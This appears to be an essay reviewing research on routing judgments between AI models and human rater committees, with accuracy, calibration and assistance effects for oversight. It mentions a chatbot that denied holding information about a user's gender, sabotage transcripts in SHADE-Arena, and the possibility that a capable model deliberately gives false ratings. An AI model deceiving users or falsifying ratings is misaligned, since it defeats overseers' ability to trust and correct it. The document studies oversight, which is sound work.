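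In other disagreements, over household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, the committees were more cautious than Sonnet, and their caution prevented more errors than it caused. The committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. The committees also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that the committees accepted.

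### Why routing recovered so little

Shi and colleagues tried three rules for choosing between the model's answer and the rater committee's answer on each item, using the confidence of both. The first took the answer with the higher confidence. The second used the committee's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both confidence scores to estimate each source's chance of being right. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, recalibration method and human–model pairing, the combined result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

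That average is biased somewhat upward because it uses whichever rule did best on the test items. But the comparison is demanding, because the better source differed between datasets and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which it was. Across all test items, routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees by agreement among repeated answers scored up to 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. That one-point gain is only about a twelfth of what a perfect choice between the two would add.

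Part of the difficulty is that finding a model's error is useful only if the reviewer gets the item right. When Sonnet was wrong, the committees were right 37% of the time (12.7 / 34.7). When Sonnet was right, they were wrong 24% of the time (15.5 / 65.3). Suppose these rates are the same at every level of confidence, and a router hands over a group of answers of which a share w is wrong. The handover then improves accuracy only if

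0.37 × w > 0.24 × (1 − w)

which requires w to be above 39%. Sonnet was wrong on 35% of all items, so handing over a random group would lower accuracy. Even a router that found a fifth of the items, with 60% of them wrong, would raise overall accuracy by only about 2.5 points.

The confidence scores weren't good enough to catch errors reliably. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement within the committees had an AUROC of 0.64. Many of the model's errors also came with full agreement among its repeated answers. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 items that the committees got right. The rule that compared confidence therefore never used the committees' answers on those items.

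A smaller experiment with the open model Qwen3.5-9B suggests that better signals are possible. In SHADE-Arena, a set of agent transcripts that may contain sabotage, the model gave the same answer all five times on 62% of items. Agreement among its answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.560, while an estimator trained to read the model's reasoning reached 0.665. Knowing whether four of the model's answers to an item were right made it possible to predict whether the fifth was right with an AUROC of 0.900, so the model's mistakes depended much more on the item than on chance.

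Recalibration lowered the ECE without finding more errors, because it changed the confidence scores but mostly kept their order. It also averaged over datasets that needed different corrections, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The overall ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual datasets, so a team that monitors only for deception would face the larger error.

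Routing by subject matter did no better. The researchers gave a language model rules, based on an earlier study, about which questions suit people and which suit AI. Its choices scored about one point below AI alone on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results all come from crowd workers, so they don't show what domain experts would add. If experts corrected, for example, 60% of Sonnet's errors and spoiled only 10% of its right answers, handing cases to them would be worthwhile whenever Sonnet was wrong on more than 14% of those cases. The hypothetical router above would then gain 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

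### Why assisted raters corrected fewer errors

The raters had help in the other two conditions. In one, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, and the raters could edit those answers.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its suggestions. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. Accuracy rose on items that the models got right, which offset these losses in the overall figures. The share of all items on which a committee could correct Sonnet dropped from 12.7% to about 7%.

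Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one such case, a chatbot gave a user an answer that assumed he was male, then denied having any information about his gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the deception. Sonnet's list included the correct reading, but two of the three raters who saw the list chose the other one.

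The subtasks often left people little to do. Gemini had already answered 96% of the cultural questions, so raters were mostly checking its answers.

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. The effect also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. But suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions, where the assistant couldn't search the web.

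### Two earlier studies

Routing had looked more promising in a study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed. Crowd workers decided the 280 sentences on which that share was 62% or less. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, then tried the approach on questions from nine sources with GPT-5-mini. The table compares the results of all three studies for unassisted raters:

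| | People alone | AI alone | Routed by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet, test items) | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% |

Fact-checking suited routing because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. (Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly too high.)

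In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and confidence did little to identify these items. On the three deception datasets, its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. The study was also far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points. The raters were lay people, and Xu and colleagues say the results could be very different with experts, particularly on graduate-level science questions.

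The two studies' findings on assistance are also closer than their headline results suggest. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. With this kind of help, routing reached 91.3%. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations, which is closer to showing a verdict. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

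Practice may explain part of the 91.3%, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%, and routing cases to them reached 90.3% accuracy. Showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Skilled reviewers may therefore need different help from beginners, or no help.

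Breaking a task into parts can also produce parts that don't serve its purpose. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to divide up a conversation that might be deceptive, it produced questions about the topic, such as gardening, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This kind of help had no effect on accuracy at detecting deception.

### Grading, judging and specialist review

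Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and pass the cases it is unsure about to another judge. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a cheap model judge which of two answers was better, and passed the case to a stronger model when the cheap model's confidence was too low. Their confidence threshold is certified, like Shen's, to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases.

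The method escalates to another model rather than a specialist, and its guarantee covers agreement with human preferences but not factual accuracy. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees from two options to several. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies them to factual questions. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it flags the answer for a person to review.

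Schools suit human review because teachers already grade the same kind of work. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), a model graded short answers when its recalibrated confidence was high and sent the rest to human graders, whose corrections then helped to retrain it. On three datasets, it graded 35% to 65% of the answers automatically. On those answers, its agreement with the reference grades was at least 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more. Agreement was 0.347 lower on the answers it sent to people, so its confidence separated easy answers from hard ones. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) concludes that simply asking a model for its confidence is a practical way to flag grades for review, as long as the threshold suits the range of scores the model tends to give. In both cases, a model that has learned a teacher's harsh marking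 could still look accurate.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied drug choices for children with epilepsy at two Ugandan clinics in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*. General-purpose models tended to follow Western prescribing habits, so the researchers had a model compare its suggestions with local prescriptions for 50 patients and write itself new instructions. They then combined predictions from several versions of those instructions and used agreement among the predictions as the measure of confidence. The system matched the doctor's prescription 95% of the time on the half of cases where it was most confident, and 99% on the most confident quarter. It would send less confident cases to a specialist.

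This is promising where specialists are scarce, but the 95% measures agreement with the treating doctor, and the study didn't measure whether the children had fewer seizures. Because it used past records, it also doesn't show how much better a specialist would do on the deferred half.

If experts' time is limited, it matters why a judge is uncertain. Lail argues that experts should label answers where the judge doesn't know what people would think, and skip those where people are known to disagree. The method treats the judge's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels. If that number is λ, the estimated share of people who would choose an answer is

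(λ × judge's predicted share + number of people who chose it) / (λ + number of labels)

Suppose the judge predicts 60%, its prediction counts as much as five labels, and both people asked so far chose the answer. The estimate is then (3 + 2) / 7, or 71%. More labels make this estimate more certain, but they don't reduce disagreement among people.

Lail tested the idea on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 crowd workers. When the system could send 10% of the pairs for more labels, choosing them by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But picking the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, because the judge was about equally trustworthy on all the pairs. A set of cases that includes both familiar and unfamiliar specialist subjects would be a better test.

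### Do people still add information as models improve?

One argument against relying on people is that models can be more accurate. GPT-5-mini beat lay raters by 19 points in the study by Xu and colleagues, and current models are much stronger. People did correct model errors in the newer study by Shi and colleagues, but its tasks were chosen because models did badly on them. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and required a screening model to score below 70%. On one rejected test, which measured whether people could spot hidden backdoors in code, a model already scored 95.8%. In everyday use, people would probably find fewer errors to correct than the 12.7% in that study.

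A stronger model may also give a better second opinion than a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that costs 277 times less than GPT-6 and passes its uncertain verdicts to a stronger model. People examined 69 items on which the cheaper judge and GPT-6 disagreed, and they agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with the cheaper judge on one. That is a good reason for a company that wants accurate verdicts at low cost to send doubtful cases to GPT-6 first.

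Human review can help even when the reviewers are less accurate than the model, because they can still correct some of its errors. The unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although their overall accuracy was slightly lower than Gemini's. On every dataset, they also got some questions right that both models missed.

*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a second source, such as an expert's review, as the improvement between the best decisions someone could make from the model's recommendation alone and the best they could make from both together. A radiologist's comment may be correct and important but have no value by this measure if the model's risk score already reflects it, or if it moves the risk from 70% to 80% when the hospital would order a biopsy at either figure. The measure doesn't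 require knowing who is more accurate, but it needs enough past cases with known outcomes, and the result can change with each new model.

Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved that don't depend on people being more accurate than models. One is that people decide what counts as good behaviour, so they are right by definition on questions of human preference. This holds for a person's own preferences, but much less for a stranger's. When Shi and colleagues asked committees which of two replies a user had preferred, the committees were right on only 46% of the test items, fewer than either model. They hadn't seen the earlier conversation, which may have explained the preference. Developers who want to know what users value should therefore ask the users.

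The other reason is that a capable model might deliberately give false ratings. Its accuracy on ordinary test questions would then be no evidence that it could be trusted on the cases that matter, and a second model might have the same fault. A less accurate human reviewer would still be useful if they judged the cases independently. Seeing a model's suggestions can undermine that independence, since the raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected only about a fifth of its errors.
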